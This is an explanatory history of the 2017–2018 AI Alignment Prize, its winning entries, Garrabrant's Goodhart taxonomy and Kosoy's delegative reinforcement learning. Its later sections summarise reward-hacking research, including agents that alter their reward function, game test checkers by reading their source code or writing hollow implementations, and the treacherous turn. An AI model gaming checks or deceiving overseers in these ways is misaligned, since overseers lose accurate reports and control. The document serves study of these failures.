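# The first AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2018: the winning entries and what became of them

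## How was the prize run, who won, and what reasons did the judges give?

The AI Alignment Prize was a series of four contests for written work on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. It ran from November 2017 to January 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers and amateurs discuss their ideas. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised it, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano paid for it. The first round closed on 31 December 2017. On 15 January 2018 the judges named six winners: Scott Garrabrant, Tobias Baumann, Vanessa Kosoy, John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Caspar Oesterheld.

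The winning entries use a few technical terms. An agent is a person or program that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. A utility function is a common way to write down those goals, and it assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards that depend on its actions. Alignment is hard partly because an agent can get very high utility or reward while doing something nobody wanted.

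### The rules

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) announced the contest on 3 November 2017, with a prize pool of $5,000 and no organisation backing it. Entries could be any length, but they had to contain new ideas about alignment and first appear online between that day and 31 December. Entrants could post a link under the announcement or email one, and the organisers said they might comment on early entries. One to five winners would share the money, with at least $2,500 for the first, $1,000 for the second and $500 for any others.

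The prize accepted technical and philosophical work, as well as strategic research on related social, economic or political questions. It excluded general AI research, and also work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems unless it was relevant to future systems smarter than humans. For examples, the organisers referred entrants to Christiano's list of open questions, *AI alignment topics*. In it, he wrote that he wanted progress that helps alignment more than it helps AI in general. He expected to fund either subjects outside the usual paradigms of machine learning or people with unusual backgrounds, and he admitted a bias towards topics he considered important. The list omits decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which Oesterheld noted when he submitted his work on the subject.

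In the rules, the organisers said only that the judging would be subjective and that Christiano would have the final word. They settled the rest in the comments. Professionals and teams could enter, and one person could submit many ideas but win only once. A paper arguing that alignment is a smaller problem than people think could also qualify. When Maxwell asked whether he could keep improving his essay after the deadline, the organisers asked for a frozen copy, to be fair to the other entrants. Garrabrant added an outline to his post after the deadline and said so in the thread.

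Blog posts were eligible, but after the results came out, one reader wrote that this had never occurred to them and that they might otherwise have submitted something.

### The winners

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported receiving over 40 entries, far more than they had hoped for. They named six winners, one more than their rules allowed, and tripled the prize pool to $15,000. Of the winners, Garrabrant and Kosoy were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment. Baumann and Oesterheld were at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), now the Center on Long-Term Risk. Maxwell and Mennen had no affiliation. The table uses the titles from MIRI's newsletter for the posts by Kosoy and Mennen.

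| Winner | Prize | Entry | Judges' stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant (MIRI) | $5,000 | *Goodhart Taxonomy*, on the ways things go wrong when an agent optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal | An excellent write-up of an idea that applies to alignment and to everyday life; breaking it down in this new way seemed very valuable |
| Tobias Baumann (FRI) | $2,000 | *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats*, on an added goal meant to draw threats away from what one cares about | Failsafes in an AI's utility function are a promising idea, and a more detailed treatment was welcome |
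| Vanessa Kosoy (MIRI) | $2,000 | Three posts on delegative reinforcement learning, in which an advisor can choose the next action instead of the agent; among them *More Precise Regret Bound for DRL* and *Why Delegative RL Doesn't Work for Arbitrary Environments* | Alignment obviously needs proofs of how well agents perform when they learn their goals from one another |
| John Maxwell (unaffiliated) | $2,000 | *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration*, a design for a safe AI | The judges "aren't fans" of the overall proposal, but found the accompanying philosophical ideas intriguing |
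| Alex Mennen (unaffiliated) | $2,000 | *Learning Goals of Simple Agents* and *Being Legible to Other Agents by Committing to Using Weaker Reasoning Systems* | The post on goals is potentially a good step for real-world alignment; the one on legibility is a neat way to think about some problems in decision theory |
| Caspar Oesterheld (FRI) | $2,000 | A post and a paper on which decision theories would arise from environments such as reinforcement learning or futarchy (decision-making by prediction markets) | A new angle of attack that leads to interesting results |

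### How the judges reasoned

That is nearly all the reasoning the judges published, with one to three sentences for each winner. They gave no scores and stated no criteria beyond the novelty that the rules required. Their reasons also differed in kind. They praised Garrabrant for a useful new treatment of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people optimise for it, though they granted that the law itself was already widely known. They cited the importance of the problem Kosoy addressed and the freshness of Oesterheld's approach. They never explained why first prize was worth two and a half times as much as the others.

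The judges' note on Maxwell is the most informative of the six. They disliked Maxwell's main proposal but awarded it a prize because they liked the ideas that accompanied it. A prize therefore rewarded a contribution to the discussion and did not mean the judges had found that the winner's scheme works.

The organisers' private advice shows more of what they valued. In *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*, Slepnev (2018) wrote up a comment he had made repeatedly, with small variations, in his emails to entrants. He compares alignment research to building a bridge. The near bank has materials that people understand, such as mathematics, physics and computer science. The far bank has things like desire, empathy and respect, which would be very useful for the bridge, but nobody knows how they work inside, so an entrant who builds with them has assumed the bridge already exists.

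He also did not think that machine learning offers a way around this. A network trained to imitate human values may pass many tests and still fail. He pointed to adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) and to the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. He concluded that researchers have to understand why the imitation behaves as it does, and he credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, with making the same point a decade earlier.

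One entrant objected in the comments that software architects routinely start with a vague design and divide it into slightly less vague parts, so leaving a part unspecified is not a serious flaw. The entrant argued that breaking an impossibly hard problem into extremely hard parts is progress, and that a contest is a good place for such work because academic journals already publish the bottom-up kind. The reply, evidently from Slepnev, said that the entrant's post began with several good steps but then spent many pages on a software design that did not advance his understanding of alignment at all, and "That's the criterion I use." He added that perhaps contestants needed to be told to push the frontier of understanding forward by an inch rather than try to solve all of alignment at once. The entrant was probably Maxwell, since this criticism closely matches the verdict on his entry.

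Another commenter thought the warning was too broad. The commenter argued that people may never be able to write down a full theory of human values, so some learned model will have to represent them. A proof about the training method could justify trusting that model even if nobody can work out everything it has learned. The reply was that such a proof is possible but very hard, and that any progress would be welcome. The warning is therefore about black boxes that come with no argument for why they will behave well.

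Outsiders could not easily check how the judges applied their criteria. When a reader asked for links to every entry, an organiser declined because much of the prize's value came from drawing attention to the winners alone. Another reader suggested publishing everything with clear labels. Many of the losing entries are still linked in the comments under the original rules, but those sent by email are not, and most of the feedback to entrants was private. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that looked briefly into much larger alignment prizes in 2022, warned that people may avoid or stop trusting a contest if they cannot see how the judging works. It also thought that the approval of a few alignment researchers was a weak incentive for someone outside the field. The lack of transparency matters less here than it would for a prize of millions, since only $15,000 was at stake and the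 judges said from the start that they would be subjective. Still, outsiders cannot tell how much better the six winners were than the other entries.

### Did the prize cause the work?

The best evidence that the prize made a difference comes from Garrabrant. His post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about 20 percent written, and he said he would probably not have finished it without the prize. He also credited the prize with getting him to write in public, and so with the posts that followed. He was not just grateful for the money, because he had already thanked the organisers for getting him to write something he had been putting off when he submitted the entry, weeks before the results. But he also pointed them to an earlier post that had all but one of the categories, though it didn't name them, gave fewer examples and didn't cover how to mitigate the failures. By his own account,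 then, the prize got him to finish an idea he mostly had already.

Some people who won nothing told similar stories. One entrant revived a blog after four years of silence, and another wrote up an idea that had been on their mind for several months. A reader of the results said the prize had moved them to put real effort into alignment, and that they were confident the money had nothing to do with it. The original rules had made no impression on them, but they were motivated by seeing among the winners someone they had once argued with on LessWrong and considered an equal.

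These comments are limited evidence of the prize's effect. The commenters were describing what they would otherwise have done, which is hard to know, and most of them were writing to thank the organizers. People the prize didn't affect had little reason to comment, though some did when it ended. One had considered writing more in the hope of winning, but in the end did no extra work. I find it hard to doubt Garrabrant's case, given the draft and the timing, but we can't tell from a handful of comments what share of the 40-odd entries the prize brought about.

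The organisers did not require that the prize had prompted the winning work. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper on the sources of misalignment. A commenter objected that the paper was already in progress and so was no example of work the prize had stimulated. Christiano seems to have written the reply, since its author speaks of the prize money as his own. He wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, whether or not a particular payment changed what they did. If judges rewarded only work that the prize had caused, he argued, every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had made a difference, and he thought there was too much pressure to do that already. This is a good argument for his policy, but the pressure he describes is also a reason to discount the testimonials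 a little.

### The later rounds and the end of the prize

| Round | Entry period | Entries | Prizes | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 15 January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The prize money for the four rounds totalled $60,000. The LessWrong wiki page lists the total as $50,000, but this is an addition error, since the page's own figures for each round match the organisers' announcements and add up to $60,000.

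Two of the first-round winners won again in later rounds. Garrabrant took second prize in round two ($4,000) and shared one of the two first prizes in round four ($7,500) with Abram Demski for their *Embedded Agency* sequence. Kosoy took fourth prize in round two ($2,000) and first prize in round three ($7,500). Excluding Garrabrant's share of the joint award, the two received $20,500 in total, just over a third of all the prize money. Kosoy later said that her round-three essay, which set out her research agenda, would probably not exist without the prize, or would have come much later, because she was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems.

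Entries fell by two thirds between the second and third rounds. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) suspected that two and a half months had been too short, so they kept the fourth round open until the end of the year. They also limited each participant to one entry, and received ten. On 20 January 2019, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) named the last winners in *Announcement* and closed the prize, saying that participation had slowed from round to round and that the prize was not worth continuing in its current form.

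In the discussion underneath, which was franker, Slepnev said he thought that novelty had drawn people to the first rounds and then worn off, and that the prize offered too little money and prestige. In his view, nobody would do good safety work for just a chance at $5,000, and as entries fell, winning would become less prestigious, which would reduce entries further. The organiser who had proposed stopping, apparently also Slepnev, admitted that a project that isn't growing is no fun to work on, even for an important cause.

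Not everyone accepted the diagnosis. One commenter pointed out that fewer entries give each entrant a better chance of winning, so the number of entries should level off above zero, and the organisers could always stop once a round produced nothing worth a prize. Another thought it would take more than a year of dependable prizes before less established researchers began to plan around them. Several people blamed the list of winners, saying it had filled up with people who already worked on alignment, which led amateurs to conclude that they could not compete. This explanation has some support, since even in the first round $11,000 of the $15,000 went to people at MIRI and FRI. But Alexander Turner, who won second prize in round three, developed his entry in his spare time while doing research on molecule design.

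Slepnev guessed that ten times as much prize money would mostly attract bad entries. The ELK prize, a later contest hosted on LessWrong, is a partial test of this. It drew 197 entries, 32 of which won a total of $274,000. Larger prizes can evidently attract more people, and some of their entries are worth paying for.

By the end of the thread, Slepnev had come to think that a prize for the best work was the wrong way to attract beginners, because they need small, steady rewards, and that a flat subsidy for study and mentoring might work better. Mowshowitz promised to write up his lessons from the prize within a month and asked readers to pester him if he didn't. They did so several times, but he seems never to have published the post.

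## What does the Goodhart Taxonomy say, and has it held up?

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Most people know a later version, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Garrabrant's post claims that the law covers several different phenomena. He describes at least four ways that optimising a proxy (U) can separate it from the true goal (V), which he calls regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial Goodhart. The distinction matters because a remedy for one may be useless against another.

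Most of Garrabrant's examples come from basketball, usually with height as the proxy and skill as the goal. A reader proposed the idea in the comments, and he added it to the post.

### The four types

Regressional Goodhart happens because a proxy is partly noise. If U is the proxy, V is the true value and X is random error, then U = V + X. Options with a very high U tend to have a high V, but they also tend to have a high X, so V is usually lower than U suggests. If V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of V for a given U is U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), which is U/2. An option that scores 4 on the proxy should therefore be worth about 2. In basketball, height does help, but the best player at the time was 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties probably wouldn't be as good.

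Garrabrant considers this the most benign type and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all. The best choice is still the option with the highest U, because a score of 6 predicts a V of 3, which is more than 2. A proxy that correlates more closely with the goal also helps. Anyone who also wants an accurate estimate of V can apply the formula or check the winning option against a second proxy with independent errors, as machine learning researchers do when they hold back data for testing.

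Causal Goodhart comes from treating a correlation as a cause. If the goal V causes the proxy U, or something else causes both, the two will be correlated, but raising U by another route won't change V. Garrabrant's example is someone who wants to be taller, notices that tall people are good at basketball, and starts practising. The test for this type is whether the problem goes away when you select cases where U is already high instead of raising U. It does in this example, because selecting good basketball players finds tall people even though training doesn't make anyone taller. The remedy is to stick to selection, or to check that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on it.

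Garrabrant admitted he had no good AI example of the causal type. He thought most AI systems did not act in environments where it would come up, and that those that did could easily avoid it. Even his human examples, such as eating caviar to become rich, sounded obnoxious to him.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy U correlates with the goal V in ordinary conditions, but very high values of U occur in unusual conditions, where the correlation may fail. Height usually helps in basketball, for example, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play.

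The mathematical version takes two strongly correlated quantities, a proxy U and a goal V, and removes every point outside a circle. Suppose the circle is U² + V² < 100, and U and V have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9. At U = 6, the correlation predicts a V of about 5.4, which is well within the circle's limit of 8. At U = 9.9, it predicts about 8.9, but V can't be more than about 1.4. Above about U = 7.4, the largest possible V is lower than the correlation predicts, and it keeps falling as U rises. Picking the option with the highest U therefore works well in a search through a modest number of options, but a search through an enormous number ends up near U = 10 and V = 0.

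Removing the circle leaves an ordinary pair of correlated normal variables. Extremal Goodhart then disappears but regressional Goodhart remains, which is how Garrabrant distinguishes the two. His remedy for extremal Goodhart is to choose a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads to unfamiliar situations. Quantilization does this by having an agent pick at random from the better options instead of taking the very best, and regularisation does it by penalising extreme solutions.

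Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent has a goal W that competes with your goal V for the same resources. If that agent knows you are selecting on the proxy U, it has a reason to make high U coincide with high W. An example is aspiring NBA players lying about their height. A commenter found a real case: a Stanford player called Collins told the team's publicist in his junior year that he wanted to be seven feet tall, and was listed at seven feet from then on. Garrabrant also classed an AI's treacherous turn as adversarial Goodhart. Extremal Goodhart can happen without an adversary, but an adversary can exploit it, because a few extreme cases are easier to manipulate than all of them.

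Garrabrant had little to offer as a remedy. One idea was to keep the metric secret, which may work on employees but probably not on a superintelligence. The other was to choose a proxy so simple, and optimise it so hard, that adversaries have no room to add anything. If you ask for the fastest possible way to Mars, a plan that involves building a murderous superintelligence may lose to one that just builds the rocket. But the fastest plan probably also involves acceleration that no human can survive, which is an extremal Goodhart failure. Garrabrant stressed that this was the best plan he had, but not a good one.

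### The paper with Manheim

David Manheim, who had written about metrics and was finishing a dissertation, was evidently one of the first people to comment on the post. He said he ought to get in touch about formalising the idea. By 27 March 2018, as Garrabrant wrote in MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Manheim had helped turn the taxonomy into a more detailed paper. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018; revised February 2019) describes a regulator who can't observe the goal and therefore allows only states in which a metric exceeds a threshold. That selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects arise when the regulator intervenes, and adversarial ones when other agents respond. The paper subdivides every category except regressional Goodhart.

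| Type | Subtype | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal | Model insufficiency | A simplified model fits the observed range, but selection leads to a range where the terms it left out matter |
| Extremal | Change in regime | The relationship itself is different at extreme values, as wind behaves differently above a certain altitude |
| Causal | Shared cause | The regulator acts on something that drives both metric and goal; a teacher who trains general test-taking skills makes two tests correlate less |
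| Causal | Intermediary | The regulator fixes a link in the chain that leads from goal to metric |
| Causal | Metric manipulation | The regulator sets the metric directly, like a teacher who changes the grades |
| Adversarial | Misalignment | An agent acts first, knowing which metric the regulator will use |
| Adversarial | Cobra effects | The regulator's own incentive backfires, as when people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

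The causal type changed between the original post and the paper. In the post, it was essentially a mistake about what causes what. In the paper, it can happen even to a regulator who understands everything correctly, since building many windmills in a windy place may slow the wind. If the regulator misreads the causes but only selects among options rather than intervening, Manheim and Garrabrant count the result as regressional or extremal.

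In their model of adversarial misalignment, an agent can turn a regulator's choice to its own advantage just by limiting the states the regulator can choose from. Suppose the regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus some noise X that averages zero. Before the regulator chooses, the agent keeps only the states in which its own goal multiplied by X is high. In those states, X and the agent's goal are either both high or both very low. The regulator then selects for a high metric, which tends to mean a high X, and so picks the states the agent likes. The agent's rule wouldn't help it without the regulator's selection, because across all states the product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal.

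### Is regressional Goodhart really Goodhart?

In 2019 a LessWrong user published three objections to the taxonomy. One was that regressional Goodhart isn't what Goodhart's law is about, because the measure doesn't collapse. Seven-foot basketball players are still better on average than players of 6'3", so height remains the decent but imperfect measure it was before anyone selected on it. Another objection was that the adversarial type is far too broad. The third was that this type is defined by agents while the others have statistical definitions, which makes it hard to show that the categories cover every case without overlapping. By the time of the post, the critic had more or less accepted this definition and agreed that an adversarial category was worth having if someone divided it further.

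The complaint about regressional Goodhart is mostly right. In the worked example, the expected V is U/2 whether U is 4, 6 or 60, so an analyst who knows this can predict V equally well at each value. The regularity does collapse in one narrow sense. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that when goal and error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero among options with ever higher proxy scores. They call this benign because the expected value of the goal keeps rising. The critic had also noticed the falling correlation, but doubted that Garrabrant meant this.

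The larger problem is that regressional Goodhart is not harmless if the error has heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are not especially rare. An enormous U is then nearly always an enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that an AI system can in this case earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training. Penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour doesn't reliably prevent this. Garrabrant's advice to take the highest score therefore needs a condition he didn't state, that the error doesn't have heavy tails. This may often hold, since the same paper found errors consistent with light tails in several open-source reward models.

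Majka and El-Mhamdi also credit Manheim and Garrabrant with separating the cases, but say they did not fully formalise the problem. Their own scheme sorts cases by outcome rather than mechanism: the goal may reach its maximum, stall below it or fall to its minimum, depending on the tails of the distributions and on how the error relates to the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which argues for a limit on optimising general-purpose AI, draws on the same kind of analysis. Sorting by outcome is more precise, but a designer who learns that the goal will fall still needs to know why.

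Manheim replied to the 2019 critic that the joint paper had already conceded that the adversarial type was less clear than the others. He had since tried to sort out cases with several agents in another paper, with less success than he'd hoped. His main point was that every failure involving several agents is really a single-agent failure set off by misaligned goals or poor coordination. That largely answers the complaint about mixed definitions. On this view, the taxonomy has three types of failure instead of four, each a statistical mechanism, and "adversarial" describes who triggers them.

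### From proxies to AI systems

Garrabrant had no AI example of causal Goodhart. The alignment researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar gave one in 2019, when they mapped the taxonomy onto the ways an AI's objective can go wrong. They traced, step by step, how a designer's wishes are translated into the behaviour of the finished system.

The designer first chooses a formal framework, and even the best reward function within it only approximates what the designer wants. Krakovna and Kumar called that gap regressional Goodhart. The reward function the designer actually writes may be worse than the best one, which they classed as extremal Goodhart. In a boat-racing game, for example, the agent went in circles hitting the same reward blocks instead of following the track, a case of regime change. An agent whose reward function leaves out vases may break them, a case of model insufficiency.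 The running code can also have flaws. In the game Rocks & Diamonds, the agent is supposed to deliver diamonds, but it can alter its reward function so that rocks count too. This raises the reward without increasing the number of diamonds, as in Garrabrant's causal model.

Adversarial Goodhart had no place of its own in the sequence, because an adversary can exploit a gap at any step. The two researchers also doubted their distinction between regressional and extremal Goodhart, since a badly chosen framework could itself cause extremal failures. Few people responded, and one of the two later concluded that connecting such maps was less valuable than they had thought.

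### Measuring overoptimisation

The taxonomy proved more useful to researchers with data to explain. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI studied reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers train chatbots to score well on them, so a reward model is a proxy for human judgement. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as the true goal. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Then they optimised language models against each proxy by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

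The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula R = d(α − βd), where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting value at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000 and confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the decline.

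They then interpreted the curve using the four types. Regressional Goodhart alone, with noise that is normal or tightly bounded, could never make the gold score fall as the proxy rose. The score did fall, so either the noise was of another kind or there was another cause. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the language model would keep writing well past the point where length helps. They interpreted α as reflecting regressional Goodhart and β as reflecting mostly extremal Goodhart. Causal effects would look much like regressional ones in their data. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the formulas might break down for stronger models.

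The argument from the falling score is a good use of the taxonomy, because it rules out an explanation. Matching types to α and β is only an interpretation, because none of the experiments isolates one type from the others. In the LessWrong thread on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a reader asked why Goodhart effects should separate so neatly. The reply was that only part of the regressional type separates cleanly and the rest is "a bit blurry".

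The results also gave little support for regularisation as a remedy. In the reinforcement learning runs, penalising distance from the original model acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this could depend on their training settings.

Randomising the choice did better in a later experiment. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a proxy that was accurate except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5 percent, choosing at random with tuned odds that favoured higher scores gave about 10 percent more true reward than always taking the top response, once n reached around 50. The method closely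 resembles quantilization, but tuning the odds requires a sample of true scores. Khalaf and colleagues describe the problem as a winner's curse, which Garrabrant classes as regressional Goodhart, but the proxy they built shows a clear change in regime.

They also proved that under best-of-n, the true score changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't guarantee that the true score will collapse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example, a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

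### Reward hacking in 2026

Researchers now usually call these failures reward hacking, and many study it without using the four types. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length but not for being right. The proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 50 percent, which is chance, to 7.2 percent. The model had mostly stopped answering, and the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90 to 10.9 percent. Of the roughly 35 answers it still gave, 65.7 percent were right, but that is too few answers to show that its legal ability survived. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (word fragments), but the reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words, so the model filled the available space and often left no room for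 the answer at the end.

The token limit acts like the circle in Garrabrant's example, since near the limit, more of the proxy leaves less room for the goal. The match is imperfect, though, because there may never have been much of a relationship to break down. The correlation between the proxy and correctness hovered around zero during training.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) applied the types to Terminal-Wrench, a benchmark whose makers prompted AI agents to cheat on command-line tasks. The researchers class its 2,243 "hollow implementation" runs, which satisfy the checker without a real solution, as extremal. They class reading the checker's source code to extract the expected output as adversarial, and exploiting a loophole in the task's wording as causal. They propose labelling every run by type and by the checker flaw that allowed it.

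Such labels would be hard to agree on. A hollow implementation raises the test score without producing working code, which is what Garrabrant meant by causal Goodhart. The definitions have also drifted. Belenky and colleagues describe regressional Goodhart as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), on why AI systems promise to follow instructions about process and then don't, similarly calls its theorem a regressional case in which the correlation "breaks at the optimum". In Garrabrant's scheme, a correlation that breaks at high values is closer to extremal Goodhart. The difference matters because he recommends taking the highest score in the regressional case and avoiding it in the extremal one.

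Researchers have also classified these failures in other ways. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a 2022 scheme based on the designer's error: giving the right things the wrong weights, measuring the wrong concept, or measuring over too narrow a range. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), sorts by what the model exploits, from surface features of the text to the environment. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) credits Manheim and Garrabrant with separating benign drift from optimisation that seeks out the gap between the proxy and the goal, but treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator alone.

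*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses only two categories. In the Goodhart regime, the evaluation stays fixed and the agent shifts its effort towards whatever the evaluation covers, so better coverage helps. In the Campbell regime, the agent also makes its work harder to evaluate, without altering the evaluator's code. This is a more specific threat than Garrabrant's adversarial type. The paper proves its results for the Goodhart regime, but its claims about the Campbell regime are still conjecture.

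## How did the winners propose that an AI learn safely and learn goals?

A reinforcement learning agent finds out what an action does by trying it, but some actions can't be undone. Vanessa Kosoy's three winning posts deal with this problem. In her approach, delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), the agent can hand a decision to an advisor, such as a human. Kosoy proved that under certain conditions such an agent performs almost as well as possible in the long run.

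### Why exploration is dangerous

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of an environment with two actions, a and b. The agent gets a reward of 1 each round as long as it takes a. If it ever takes b, it enters a trap, a state where it gets 0 forever, whatever it does. In a twin environment the actions are swapped, so a leads to the trap. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap. If it always takes a, it loses no reward in the first environment and nearly all of it in the second.

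Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much less reward it gets than the best policy would have got. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. That average doesn't shrink to zero for an agent in a trap, because its regret keeps growing at the same rate forever.

Most proofs avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. Episodic proofs either assume that the environment resets after each episode or ignore the lasting effects of earlier mistakes. If those effects are ignored, an agent that wrecks a spaceship in one episode has no regret in the next, because even the best policy couldn't fly the wreck. Kosoy points out that algorithms with this sort of guarantee for a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they come across.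 That is acceptable in a simulation but not in real surgery or a real rescue, and a simulation of those tasks may leave out something important.

### What the advisor must do

In each round of DRL, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor picks the action, and the agent sees the choice and its result. A researcher called this arrangement "ask for help" in 1997, but Kosoy knew of no previous regret bound for it.

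In every state, the advisor must never take an action that leads to a trap, and it must take an optimal action with probability above some number ε. Such an advisor can still be bad at the task. If there are ten actions and no traps, an advisor who picks at random takes the best action a tenth of the time, which is enough for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated would do no better than the advisor, so it has to learn to act for itself.

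Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, introduced these conditions a month before the contest opened. In her previous version, only the advisor could see the reward, and the advisor had to be more likely to take the optimal action than any other. In delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), the agent sees the reward too, and the advisor can be much worse, but the guarantee is weaker. Over n rounds, the bound on regret grows as n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3). For a million rounds, that is about 32,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

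Mowshowitz and colleagues praised work on agents that learn goals from each other. That description fits her previous version better than DRL, in which the agent mainly learns which actions are safe and how the environment works.

### The algorithm

The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, all equally probable. Each describes both how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. The agent then works as follows:

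1. At the start of each interval of T rounds, it picks one hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones.
2. In each round, it finds an action that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis still on the list. If there is one under which the advisor would never take the action, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
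4. It observes the new state, and the advisor's action if it delegated, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If the hypothesis it was following is gone, it takes only actions that pass the check until the interval ends, and delegates when there are none.

The check works because the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take must be safe. The agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor take that action in that state. Kosoy stressed this to a commenter who thought the AI could only repeat what it had seen a human do. If it were limited in that way, regret would grow with the number of states instead of the number of hypotheses.

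In the two-action example, the agent needs to delegate only once. Suppose a is the safe action and the agent happens to pick the correct hypothesis, so it proposes a. Under the other hypothesis, a is fatal and the advisor would never take it, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes a, which rules out the wrong hypothesis. From then on, the agent takes a without asking.

Discarding improbable hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Without this step, a hypothesis with a one-in-a-billion probability could keep it asking for help indefinitely. A reader of Kosoy's earlier work had wondered why an agent would ever stop asking if a fatal action is always possible. Kosoy replied that total utility is bounded, so even a trap can reduce it by only a limited amount, and the agent can accept a risk that shrinks towards zero as it plans further ahead.

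### The regret bound

How far ahead the agent plans depends on its discount factor γ, a number just below 1. A reward n rounds away counts for γⁿ as much as one now, so an agent with γ = 0.99 looks roughly 100 rounds ahead, or 1/(1 − γ). Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1. Her October 2017 post had already shown that the bound falls with the fourth root of 1 − γ, and *More Precise Regret Bound for DRL* worked out what else it depends on. For γ close enough to 1, the 2019 paper gives the bound as

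C × [(1 − γ) × N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t + 1)]^(1/4)

Here C is a fixed constant and |A| is the number of actions. The quantity t measures how bad a mistake can be when the agent can recover from it. It is linked to the mixing time, the time the environment takes to settle into its long-run pattern under the best policy. The bound is therefore worse if the environment settles slowly, there are many actions, or the advisor rarely takes an optimal one.

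The fourth root makes progress slow. To cut the bound tenfold, the agent has to look 10,000 times further ahead. This comes from a trade-off between four kinds of loss. Averaged over the hypotheses, regret is at most a constant times the sum of these terms:

| Term | Where the loss comes from |
|---|---|
| ηN | The agent may discard the true hypothesis |
| t/T | An interval may end in a worse state than the best policy would have reached |
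| √((1 − γ) T ln N / η) | The agent follows wrong hypotheses while it is learning |
| (1 − γ) T ln N (1/ε + \|A\|) / η² | The advisor may choose a safe but poor action when the agent delegates |

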